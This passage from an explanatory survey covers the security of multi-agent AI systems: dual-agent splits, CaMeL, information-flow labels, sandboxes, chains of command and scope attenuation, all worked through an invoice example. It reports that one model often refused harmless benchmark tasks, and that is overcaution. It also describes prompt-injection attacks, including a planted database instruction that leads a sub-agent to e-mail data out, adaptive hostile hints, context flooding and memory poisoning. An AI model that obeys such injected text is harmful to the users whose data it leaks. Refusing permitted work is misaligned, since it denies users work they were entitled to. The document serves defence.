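| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

Splitting the agent clearly accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The size of the effect is less certain, since a model's output varies from run to run and some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt against the undefended agent. Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, also didn't test attackers who knew about the split. Such an attacker could target the structured summary's free-text fields for the e-mail body and action items. Injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries. The actor read it but didn't act on it, so the absence of successful attacks depends partly on how that model behaved.

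Jacob and colleagues remove that dependence by banning free text. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted material and may return only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list fixed in advance. A privileged agent uses these values to decide what to do. The researchers built three agents with this design and compared each with an ordinary version.

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed | Attacks succeeding, ordinary | Attacks succeeding, typed |
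|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The calendar agent received a list of time slots. Both sets of values contained nearly everything the privileged agent needed. The bug-fixing agent received file numbers, line numbers and a category of bug, but not the reporter's explanation of what had gone wrong, and its success rate fell by 23.3 points.

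False values still get through in all three. A dishonest reviewer can give a product an undeserved 10, although the shopping agent limits the effect of any one review by using the median score. Designing the fields also took work, and Jacob and colleagues tested the bug-fixing format extensively before settling on it. Invoice matching seems closer to scheduling than to bug fixing because its results fit into a few numbers.

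If an agent's results can't be passed on without free text, a designer can limit the text's length. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), an Explore Agent reads the untrusted material and tracks what a Safe Agent has done so far. At each step it may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, which a detector first checks for injected instructions. Hu and colleagues tested this design with GPT-5.2 on 232 bug-fixing tasks. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed the injected instructions in 97.0% of attacks. When the two agents couldn't communicate, both figures were zero. With hints, they fixed 62.5% of the bugs and followed none of the injected instructions.

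Hu and colleagues then tried an attack designed with knowledge of the system. A planted instruction told the Explore Agent to copy out a hostile hint that another model had optimized. In a separate test, the agent complied with this instruction every time. The Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. The attack never worked again when they reran those 11 tasks five times each, so its success seems to depend largely on chance. Short hints thus recover what typed fields lose on this kind of work, but they offer a low probability of failure instead of a guarantee.

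### Fixing the plan before reading the data

An agent can also commit to its actions before it sees anything an attacker might have written. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this pattern, called plan-then-execute. A planner writes the full list of steps from the user's request alone, and an executor carries them out, so text the executor reads along the way can't add a step. The system can also limit each step to the tools assigned to it.

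The plan constrains the agent's actions but not the data that flows through them. In one example, the plan is to find a company report on the web, summarize it and e-mail the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't change the plan, but can put a phishing message in the report, and the agent will deliver it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, was designed to control the data as well. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of how it works. It uses two models, following a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program calls for it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program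 and makes the tool calls. For the October task, the program might look like this:

```python
for invoice in read_invoices("October"):
    claim = extract(invoice, ["supplier_number", "amount"])
    entry = read_ledger(claim.supplier_number, "October")
    if claim.amount != entry.amount:
        address = look_up_email(claim.supplier_number)
        save_draft(address, claim.amount, entry.amount)
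```

The `extract` line calls the quarantined model. A hidden instruction in an invoice may corrupt the values that model returns, but the program has no line that makes a payment. The privileged model never reads the invoice, so the instruction doesn't prompt it to add one.

The interpreter also attaches two tags to every value. One records where the value came from and what it passed through, and the other lists who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. Suppose a hostile invoice gives another supplier's number. The program would address a draft to that supplier and include the amount on the invoice. If the company's tools had tagged the invoice with its true sender, a policy could refuse the draft because the recipient isn't allowed to read the amount. An invoice with the right supplier number but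 a false amount would still pass every check.

### What followed CaMeL

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's first tests showed that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. The security result has held up better than the performance result. When Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. They had cut retries from ten to three to save money, but the original figure was only about 35%.

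CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a program too early. A CaMeL agent can only follow branches that its program already contains, so it can't add a step it later discovers it needs, as an ordinary agent can.

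Some tasks need plans with many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the plan has to cover every window and dialogue box that might appear. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

Because the plan exists before anything runs, software can examine it in advance. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long job may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to translate the program into a map of its possible states and test that map against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens along a sequence of steps. One of their rules is

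$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one that derives from an untrusted source. The rule therefore rejects any plan in which untrusted data could determine who receives a payment or how much. When a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT produces an example of a path that breaks it, which the privileged model uses to repair the plan. The check assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. The payment rule would also forbid paying the amount printed on any invoice, so an accounts department would need a trusted step that confirms the amount first.

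CaMeL's protection of a single agent doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator and two sub-agents, each running CaMeL separately. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, a workplace chat service. One sub-agent fetched the details from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to e-mail them to an outside address. The orchestrator's planning model never received the planted text, but its program pasted the summary into its message to the second sub-agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. That sub-agent's planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that sent the e-mail.

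The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two compartments. One holds the instruction, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The tests used MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator passes work to two to four specialized sub-agents. With 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

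The undefended average mostly reflects two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help. And since the attacks came from a benchmark designed for single agents, the 0.2% probably understates what an attacker could do by aiming at the boundary, as the Slack example did. All the remaining successes under separate CaMeL agents crossed the boundary in that way. Multi-CaMeL also inherits a flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss cases where untrusted data affects a value only indirectly, by deciding which branch the program takes. (Which agents may instruct which others is a further question, since a message can be free of outside text and still come from an agent with no right to send it.)

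### Labelling information

A system can let the agent decide as it goes, instead of fixing a whole plan, and restrict its choices based on what it has read. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels every piece of data for confidentiality (who may see it) and integrity (how far to trust it). In a simple version of this scheme, one untrusted document makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent loses its sensitive tools from then on. The October agent would lose the right to write drafts as soon as it opened an invoice.

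FIDES avoids this by hiding tool results in variables that the planning model can't read, but only when showing a result would worsen the conversation's labels. If the conversation already contains confidential ledger entries, another entry doesn't change the labels and stays visible, while the text of an invoice goes into a variable. The planning model can ask a question about a hidden value, but the answer must take a permitted form, such as yes or no. FIDES then uses fixed rules to check each proposed tool call against the labels. The agent can react to what it learns, which CaMeL's planner can't do. However, Hu and colleagues argue that it is hard to design a fixed set of questions and answers for tasks where the useful information is scattered through a long text.

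*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which attaches labels to the agents, tools and databases themselves. As the system runs, SEAgent builds a graph of how information passes between them, across all the agents and over several rounds of conversation. Each rule specifies a forbidden path through the graph and whether to block the action or ask the user. For example, a company could block any path from the invoice folder to the payment system, however many agents it passes through.

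Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their benchmarks succeeded against SEAgent and that it completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that puts each tool in its own compartment with its own model under a central planner, did much worse on ordinary tasks, with success falling by up to 34%. SEAgent's results depend on people labelling everything correctly and writing rules that suit the work. The October task requires moving information from suppliers' invoices to outgoing e-mail, so a rule that blocked every path from outside text to the mailbox would prevent the agent from doing its job.

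### Agents that last for one task

If an agent keeps a memory, an injected instruction can remain there after the task in which the agent read it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes AgentSandbox, which separates a persistent agent from temporary ones. The persistent agent keeps the user's profile and preferences and never deals with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, gives it only the personal information the task seems to need, and shuts it down at the end. A firewall checks what the temporary agent exchanges with the outside world, and a filter checks its results before the persistent agent receives them.

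Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, the results were as follows.

| Measure | No defence | AgentSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.8% | 82.0% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Attacks succeeding | 44.4% | 4.3% |

AgentSandbox performs almost as well as the undefended agent on ordinary work and generally does better under attack. In the banking tasks, however, it completed 67.4% under attack, compared with 78.5% for the undefended agent. Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and the comparison uses a single style of attack. The system also relies on models to decide which information a task needs, so it offers no guarantee like CaMeL's. Its particular advantage is that a compromised agent disappears when its task ends. Security then depends critically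 on the filter, because anything hostile that passes it enters the persistent agent's memory.

### Why files and network need limits together

The designs so far control tool calls, but a single call can run an entire program. To extract tables from scanned invoices, the matcher might write a script and ask the host to run it. An enforcement point that receives only the request "run this script" can't check what the script will do. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what the program can access while it runs, typically which files it can open and which other computers it can reach.

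Limiting only file access or only network access leaves a script a way out. A script with unrestricted files and no network can't send anything directly, but it can alter a start-up file or a scheduled job, which then runs outside the sandbox with full network access. A script with an open network and a few permitted files can send out their contents and reach other machines inside the company, some of which may let anyone who connects read their data. The `ping` attack on Claude Code needed both kinds of access. For the October script, a sandbox could allow reading the invoice folder and writing to one temporary folder, with no network access.

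Two separate programs can also combine their permissions. Ji and colleagues describe a known attack on Android phones in which one app can read a user's e-mail credentials and another has internet access. Neither can steal the credentials alone, but the first passes them to the second. The matcher and the writer could combine their access in the same way, so the channel between them needs as much attention as the sandbox around each.

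A sandbox also can't evaluate the content sent over a connection it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing e-mail. An injected instruction can then make the agent send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message, which the operating system won't block. Preventing this requires checking where the message's contents came from, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

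### Fixed, routed and emergent workflows

How much an attacker can change depends on who chooses the next action, and when. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from workflows by the loop of calls and results, and *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes predefined workflows as executing fixed steps. Many real systems fall between agents and workflows, with a model choosing among predefined routes.

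| Workflow | Who chooses the next action | What a hostile invoice can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | programmers, before any run | the values passing through the steps |
| Routed by a model | a model, from routes written beforehand | the values and the route |
| Emergent | a model, after seeing each result | the values and the use of any tool in scope |

A company could build the October task as a fixed workflow, using a model only to read amounts off invoices. An auditor could then list every possible action in advance. CaMeL resembles such a workflow, except that a model writes a new program for each request. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that untrusted data can still influence which branch such a program takes. In the October program, an invoice could make the quarantined model report the same amount as the ledger. The program would then take the branch that does nothing, and nobody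 would be told about the mismatch.

A sub-agent can return bad data even without an attacker. In several of the tests on industrial equipment, a sub-agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned records for similar ones. The parent's program didn't handle this case and continued with the wrong data. In the accounts department, a matcher that couldn't open October's ledger might return September's entries, and the writer would then draft dozens of mistaken complaints to suppliers. A few lines of code that compare the dates would catch this particular error, but only if someone had anticipated it.

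### What splitting costs

Dividing the work doesn't seem to reduce performance much by itself. Before adding any defence, Peters-Gill and colleagues compared each model's performance on AgentDojo, where one agent holds all the tools, and on MultiAgentDojo, where the same tools are divided among sub-agents.

| Model | One agent | Split agents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 69.1% | −4.1 |
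| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 86.6% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3% | 78.4% | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 76.3% | −2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.7% | 27.8% | +5.2 |
| Average | 71.0% | 71.7% | +0.7 |

With 97 tasks per model, each figure is uncertain by 6 to 9 points, so we can't conclude much from any of these differences. Fable 5's scores are low because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembled an attack. The tasks are short, and the sub-agents could communicate without restriction. The results are reasonable evidence that splitting office work into e-mail, calendar and files doesn't seriously harm performance, but they are weak evidence about jobs that last for days.

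Agents lose more capability when a system restricts what its parts may exchange or fixes the plan in advance. Both restrictions hinder bug fixing, because a programmer has to run the code, see what fails and revise the diagnosis. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes plan-first designs a poor fit for such exploratory work. Where a plan is workable, passing data safely between agents lowers task completion only slightly further. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on the industrial tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents, and only 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

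Context also gets lost at each boundary. An invoice might carry a note explaining that its amount differs from the ledger's because half the order will arrive in November. The matcher would understand the note, but the four typed fields have no place for it, so the writer would complain to a supplier who had done nothing wrong. Free-form summaries keep more of this detail, but they carry the risks already described and can also omit important information. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that subtle safety rules may disappear when an agent condenses a long history to fit its model's context window. A split system should therefore keep its limits in the enforcement point, where no summary can remove them.

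The effect on speed and cost depends on the design. The Twin Agent pair cost about twice as much per bug as a single agent because two models work through every step. Del Rosario and colleagues say plan-then-execute can be cheaper than an ordinary agent because the expensive model runs once or twice and smaller models or plain code do the rest. On a multi-agent benchmark, SEAgent used over 38% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) than the unprotected system.

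## Who may give orders to whom in a hierarchy of agents?

When a single agent did the whole October task, it only had to follow the clerk's request and ignore instructions inside invoices. After the split, each agent also receives messages from other agents. The writer might get an order to draft e-mails, a list of mismatches, and a note from the matcher suggesting that the company pay one supplier immediately. All of these arrive as text, so the writer needs a rule for which ones it must act on. Designers who divide a task must therefore specify who may instruct whom, in a chain of command that runs from a human through the orchestrator to the sub-agents.

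### Five layers of authority

Surapani and colleagues divide the chain into five layers. Each layer contains principals, which they define as entities whose authority, identity, policy obligations or accountability matter to a tool call.

| Layer | Role | In the October task |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Human user | starts the work and is the source of its authority | the clerk |
| 1. Operator | chooses models and tools, sets policy, issues credentials | the company |
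| 2. Orchestrator | interprets the request, divides it and assigns the parts | the agent that receives the clerk's request |
| 3. Sub-agents | carry out the parts | the matcher and the writer |
| 4. Tool endpoints | execute the calls | the invoice folder, ledger, supplier directory and mailbox |

Although the clerk is at the top, the clerk can't overrule the company. In effect, an action needs the approval of both the user and the operator. If the company forbids agents to make payments, for example, the clerk can't order one. An operator may also have connected tools that a particular user has no right to use.

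Surapani and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an orchestrator by default, even though it gives sub-agents all their orders. It is a language model that has interpreted someone's request, perhaps wrongly, so an enforcement point has to check what it proposes. Sub-agents add further risks, since each may have its own credentials and memory, and a prompt that the user never sees.

### One order and one report

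Authority and information take different routes through these layers, and Surapani and colleagues keep a separate graph for each. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow.

Suppose the clerk types, "Match October's invoices and draft e-mails about any mismatches, but leave out supplier 12, because our lawyers are dealing with them." The company's policy allows this. The orchestrator orders the matcher to compare the invoices with the ledger and later orders the writer to draft the e-mails. With each order, the orchestrator passes part of the clerk's authority down the delegation graph.

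Supplier 31 sends an invoice for $1,450, and the matcher finds $1,250 in the ledger. The matcher sends a report containing the four permitted numbers to the orchestrator, which passes it to the writer. In the provenance graph, the higher amount leads back to supplier 31, who has no authority in the company. The report can therefore supply facts for the draft, but it can't authorize anything, even though the matcher and the orchestrator that passed it on are both legitimate parts of the system.

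The two graphs meet when the writer asks to save its draft. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call with seven items, which here would be as follows.

| Item | Value for this call |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals | clerk, company, orchestrator, writer |
| Operation | save a draft |
| Target | the mailbox |
| Arguments | supplier 31's address and the two amounts |
| Delegated scope | drafts about October mismatches, except to supplier 12 |
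| Time and session | the current run of the October task |
| Provenance | address from the directory, one amount from the ledger, one from the invoice |

An enforcement point with all seven items can confirm that the writer may save this draft and that nothing in it came from an unsuitable source. If the report had also asked the company to pay supplier 31, the provenance graph would trace that request to an invoice, and the delegation graph would contain no path from a supplier to the payment system. Surapani and colleagues similarly describe prompt injection as untrusted content from layer 4 borrowing the authority of layer 0.

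Delegation is often more complicated than this, because it can branch, merge or pass between peers. If the same writer also drafts letters for the sales department, it acts on authority from two sources, as Hardy's compiler did, so each request needs to carry its own authority.

A report can also do harm when it only offers an opinion. Some agents improve their work by reading critiques of it, and Wibowo and Polyzos warn that an attacker can exploit this with a comment such as "This plan is too safe; be more aggressive". The agent may respond by removing safety constraints. In the October task, a checking agent might report that excluding supplier 12 makes the results incomplete. The orchestrator should be able to consider that complaint but not to lift the exclusion.

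### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two leading developers publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "principal" more narrowly, to mean only those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. These are Anthropic, operators and users. Other agents in a conversation may be non-principals. Documents, search results and tool results are also non-principals, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

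According to the document, when Claude, Anthropic's model, sends instructions to its own sub-agents, it acts as their operator, their user or both. It should treat the outputs they return as "conversational inputs", not as instructions from a principal. So authority runs only downwards, as in the invoice example. A supplier's agent negotiating over a bill would be outside this hierarchy. Claude should be courteous to it as long as it is courteous in return, but has no duty to follow its instructions.

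A sub-agent's obedience also has limits. Anthropic compares an operator to a relatively but not unconditionally trusted employer. Claude should generally follow instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason, and give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. A sub-agent trained this way should refuse an order to commit an obvious fraud. It would probably obey an order to send a particular figure to a particular supplier, even if an attacker controlled the orchestrator, because the order looks like ordinary accounts work.

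The constitution also lets an operator extend more trust to users, but never more than the operator has. If a user's message contains unverified text presented as coming from the operator, Claude should be wary of giving it more than user-level trust. Claude can be less wary if the text is a request for more caution, since it would accept that request from a user anyway.

The same asymmetry would suit reports from sub-agents. If the matcher reports that the clerk has approved a payment, the orchestrator should not act on the claim. If it reports that the ledger seems to be for the wrong month, the orchestrator can reasonably stop and check. (A hostile invoice could exploit this to cause delays, but delays are usually easier to repair than payments.)

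OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked authority in the order platform, developer, user and tool, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. That version also treated quoted text and tool outputs as untrusted by default, so instructions inside them counted as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that each policy and instruction has an authority level, which helps the model decide which instructions to follow when they conflict.

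The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The update also revises the chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

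If agents rank instructions by source, a sub-agent's report has no authority when it comes back as a tool output. An orchestrator's order has whatever authority the surrounding software gives it, for instance by delivering it as a user's message. A mistake in that software can therefore give a report the authority of an order. This happened in the Slack example, where a sub-agent treated an entire message as its user's request although part of it came from a database.

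The new Spec also includes guidance on how the model should use memories and other context to understand what people want. This is sensible, because a clerk doesn't want to repeat every preference, but it makes instructions harder to separate from information. An attacker might use an invoice to plant a note in an agent's memory that the clerk always pays supplier 31 on the day. Although the note isn't an instruction, it could change how the agent interprets the clerk's next instruction.

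### Rules that training teaches and rules that software enforces

Both documents describe behaviour that the developers try to instil through training. This makes a model more likely to respect the chain of command, but cannot stop a model that disregards it. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) calls the Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

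The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Some of Anthropic's specialized models don't fully fit it, and other developers' models have different rules or none. A company that uses sub-agents from several sources can't assume that they all follow the same chain of command.

An enforcement point blocks a forbidden call however persuasive the order was. But software can only enforce limits stated in terms it can check, such as the sender, tool, recipient or amount. It can't determine whether a stern reminder is a fair interpretation of "draft e-mails about any mismatches". That takes judgment, so training still matters for the many decisions that fall within an agent's scope.

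Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer cultivating judgment to setting rules, because rules often fail to anticipate situations, but they accept that clear rules make more sense when errors would do serious harm or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Payments to suppliers meet both conditions and so call for clear rules, while the tone of a reminder meets neither and can be left to judgment.

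*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a strict form of enforcement for large companies. One component proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, and a third issues a token for that specific action. An enforcement point then verifies the token before the target system acts. If an enforcement point covers every path, the keys are intact, and the target system executes exactly the verified action, the design guarantees that every action it admits has a verified authorization, but not that the authorization was wise. The model is conceptual and has no measurements, so its overhead in practice is unknown.

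### An experiment with enforced ranks

Mao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSafe*, tested software that enforces ranks between agents. Each agent $v$ has a permission level $\ell(v)$. An agent can see information of level $i$ only if $\ell(v) \ge i$, and agent $v_i$ can send a message to agent $v_j$ only if

$$\ell(v_i) \ge \ell(v_j)$$

AgentSafe also checks whether a message comes from the agent named as its sender. It sorts accepted messages into memory layers by security level and sends irrelevant or harmful ones to a "junk" layer.

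The experiment used six ordinary agents and one attacker. Of the four kinds of attack, two exploited the relationships between agents to obtain information without authorization, and two targeted memory through misinformation or false identities. Every five turns, up to turn 50, Mao and colleagues measured the share of attacks that failed. These results are for a dataset about private information in ordinary social settings.

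| Attack | With AgentSafe, turn 5 | With AgentSafe, turn 50 | Without, turn 5 | Without, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information through relationships | 80.67% | 55.20% | 34.24% | 27.85% |
| Mixing up authorization | 85.93% | 82.50% | 50.32% | 55.00% |
| Interfering with stored information | 96.88% | 88.51% | 26.88% | 14.38% |
| Manipulating identity | 77.48% | 45.83% | 30.91% | 23.13% |

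AgentSafe helped against every attack at both points, often by a wide margin. However, its protection against identity attacks fell below half by turn 50. On a second dataset it ended at 43.75%, and protection against interference with stored information fell from 87.62% to 59.36%. One likely reason is that the identity check relies partly on a language model to extract the identities mentioned in a message. An attacker can try to mislead that model too. A cryptographic signature would identify the sender without requiring a model to interpret the text.

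The ranking rule also fits badly with ordinary delegation. If the orchestrator ranks above the matcher, it can send orders down, but the matcher can't send its report back up. Equal ranks would let the report through but would also let the matcher send orders. A single rank also can't suit the matcher, because the matcher reads both confidential ledger entries, which call for a high rank, and strangers' invoices, which are a reason to trust its messages less. FIDES handles this better by labelling confidentiality and integrity separately.

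### What a hierarchy makes easier

Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably allow all three. A clear chain of command makes actions easier to trace. If a draft reveals a competitor's prices, the company can check whether the clerk asked for them, the orchestrator gave a bad order, or the writer did more than it was told to do.

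Tracing an action to the order behind it requires records of the orders as well as the agents' identities. A log showing that a writing agent saved a draft identifies who acted, but not on whose behalf or for which task. If all the agents share one credential, the log won't even show which of them acted.

A hierarchy also gives people a place to intervene. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that layered systems match how people supervise work in settings such as energy operations, and let human supervisors bring in their expertise and intentions. The clerk can stop the October task by stopping the orchestrator, as long as the software also stops the sub-agents. Otherwise the writer may continue with the last order it received.

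An orchestrator can check results before passing them on, for example by comparing the number of invoices in the folder with the number in the matcher's report. Such a check needs information that doesn't come from the matcher. If the orchestrator sees only the report, it can catch an amount with three extra zeros but not a false amount that looks normal.

### What happens when the top fails

A compromised orchestrator can undo much of the benefit of splitting a task. It can order the matcher to report a competitor's ledger entries and then order the writer to put them in a draft. Each sub-agent stays within its scope, but the orchestrator can combine what they are all allowed to do. The limits on what may pass between agents must therefore apply to the orchestrator too. If the enforcement point accepts only the four numbers in a report, and only for October's mismatches, a compromised orchestrator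 has far less data to misuse.

Sub-agents may also be poor judges of bad orders from above. Burton (2026) reports in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests in simulated conversations. The effect may be different in a working system, where agents make tool calls. Still, the finding is a reason not to count on the writer to refuse an order that the orchestrator should never have given.

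An honest orchestrator can fail by leaving out a condition. The clerk excluded supplier 12, but the orchestrator might condense the request to "draft e-mails about these mismatches", and the writer would then contact a company in a dispute with the clerk's employer. The writer would have followed its order correctly, with no way to detect the missing condition.

Long tasks make this more likely, because instructions from the start of a conversation can fall outside the context, the text a model can process at once. Wibowo and Polyzos describe an attack called context flooding, in which someone keeps up a harmless conversation until the safety rules have dropped out of the context, then injects a malicious prompt. Systems can "pin" important instructions so that they stay in the context. For supplier 12, having the enforcement point refuse any draft to that address is safer still.

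The top of a hierarchy can also become a bottleneck. Moore points out that leaders lose touch with conditions below them when they receive too little information, and are overwhelmed when they receive too much. An orchestrator that reads every detail of 3,000 matched invoices may miss the 40 that matter. Ordinary code could pass on only the mismatches, but the orchestrator would then be less able to notice when the matcher had wrongly approved an invoice.

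### Peers and hybrids

These weaknesses are the main argument for arrangements without a permanent leader. In a peer arrangement, agents coordinate by voting, bidding or adjusting to one another's results. Moore describes such systems as robust, since no single failure stops the work, and adaptable, since agents can solve local problems without going through a superior. However, large groups of peers may struggle to act coherently. Hierarchies are more efficient overall but less robust.

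In a peer arrangement, no agent may command another, so every message between them is a request or a piece of information, and the recipient acts on it only if its own scope allows. A compromised peer therefore can't direct the others as a compromised orchestrator can. But a person or the company must grant each peer its own authority, and it is harder to say who was responsible for a decision reached over several rounds of discussion.

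Agents can also work without communicating. The company could run two matchers on the same invoices and send any disagreement to the clerk. This would catch many random errors by one matcher. It would be much less useful against a hostile invoice, because both matchers would read the same text, and two copies of one model might well make the same mistake.

Many practical systems combine these arrangements. In the contract net protocol, which Moore traces to Smith's 1980 work, a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager assigns it to the best bidder. Electricity grids use regional controllers that make local decisions under a central dispatch centre. In a 2019 machine learning system by Ahilan and Dayan, which Moore cites, a manager agent set goals for workers. The manager earned rewards for the overall result, and the workers earned rewards for meeting their goals.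 This system performed and scaled better than fully centralized or fully distributed learning.

These examples support hybrids as a way to organize work, but they don't show how well a hybrid contains a faulty agent. Mao and colleagues' experiment doesn't show this either, because it compared a system with and without enforcement rather than comparing different arrangements. A direct test would give a hierarchy, a group of peers and a set of independent agents the same task and the same faulty member, and compare how often each produced a wrong final result.

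Moore treats control and information flow as separate design features, which suggests a hybrid for the October task. The matcher and the writer could exchange facts directly, within the permitted fields, instead of through the orchestrator. Only the orchestrator could give orders, so the chain of command would stay clear. Goujon's model similarly lets peers reach agreement among themselves but puts their actions under a single authorization rule. Goujon's target is for 95% of these agreements to be reached within 500 milliseconds.

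Some hybrids also choose a temporary leader, as when a group of self-driving cars selects one to coordinate them for a stretch of road. This avoids a permanent single point of failure, but the right to give orders then moves from agent to agent. The enforcement point has to know which agent currently holds that right, and a compromised agent that is selected gains it legitimately.

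## How is authority narrowed when one agent hands work to another?

A sub-agent needs permission as well as instructions. When the orchestrator tells the matcher to compare October's invoices with the ledger, the matcher also needs permission to read both. Attenuation is the rule that each hand-off may narrow authority but never widen it. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a property of any well-formed delegation graph.

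### The formula

In its simplest form, a scope is a set of permissions, and a child agent's scope is the intersection of its parent's scope and its own role's scope:

$$S_{\text{child}} = S_{\text{parent}} \cap S_{\text{role}}$$

The role lists everything that kind of agent may ever do, and people write it once for many tasks. Suppose the company also uses its matcher to correct the ledger at year-end and its writer to answer suppliers' questions. For the October task, the parent's scope is the four permissions from the clerk's request.

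| Agent | Role's scope | Scope in the October task |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher | read invoices, read ledger, change ledger | read invoices, read ledger |
| Writer | read supplier directory, read mailbox, write drafts | read supplier directory, write drafts |

The matcher loses permission to change the ledger, and the writer loses permission to read the mailbox, because the October task includes neither permission. No later hand-off can restore them. If the matcher started a helper to read scanned invoices, the helper could receive at most the matcher's two permissions.

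Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines a scope with four parts: resources $R$, action types $A$, data classifications $D$ and forbidden combinations of actions $X$. At a hand-off, the resources and the forbidden combinations change as follows:

$$R_{\text{child}} = R_{\text{parent}} \cap R_{\text{role}} \qquad X_{\text{child}} = X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

When one agent hands work to another, the second agent can't receive any resources, action types or data classifications beyond those the first was allowed. It also inherits all of the first agent's prohibitions and may be given more. Software outside the agents calculates the resulting permissions.

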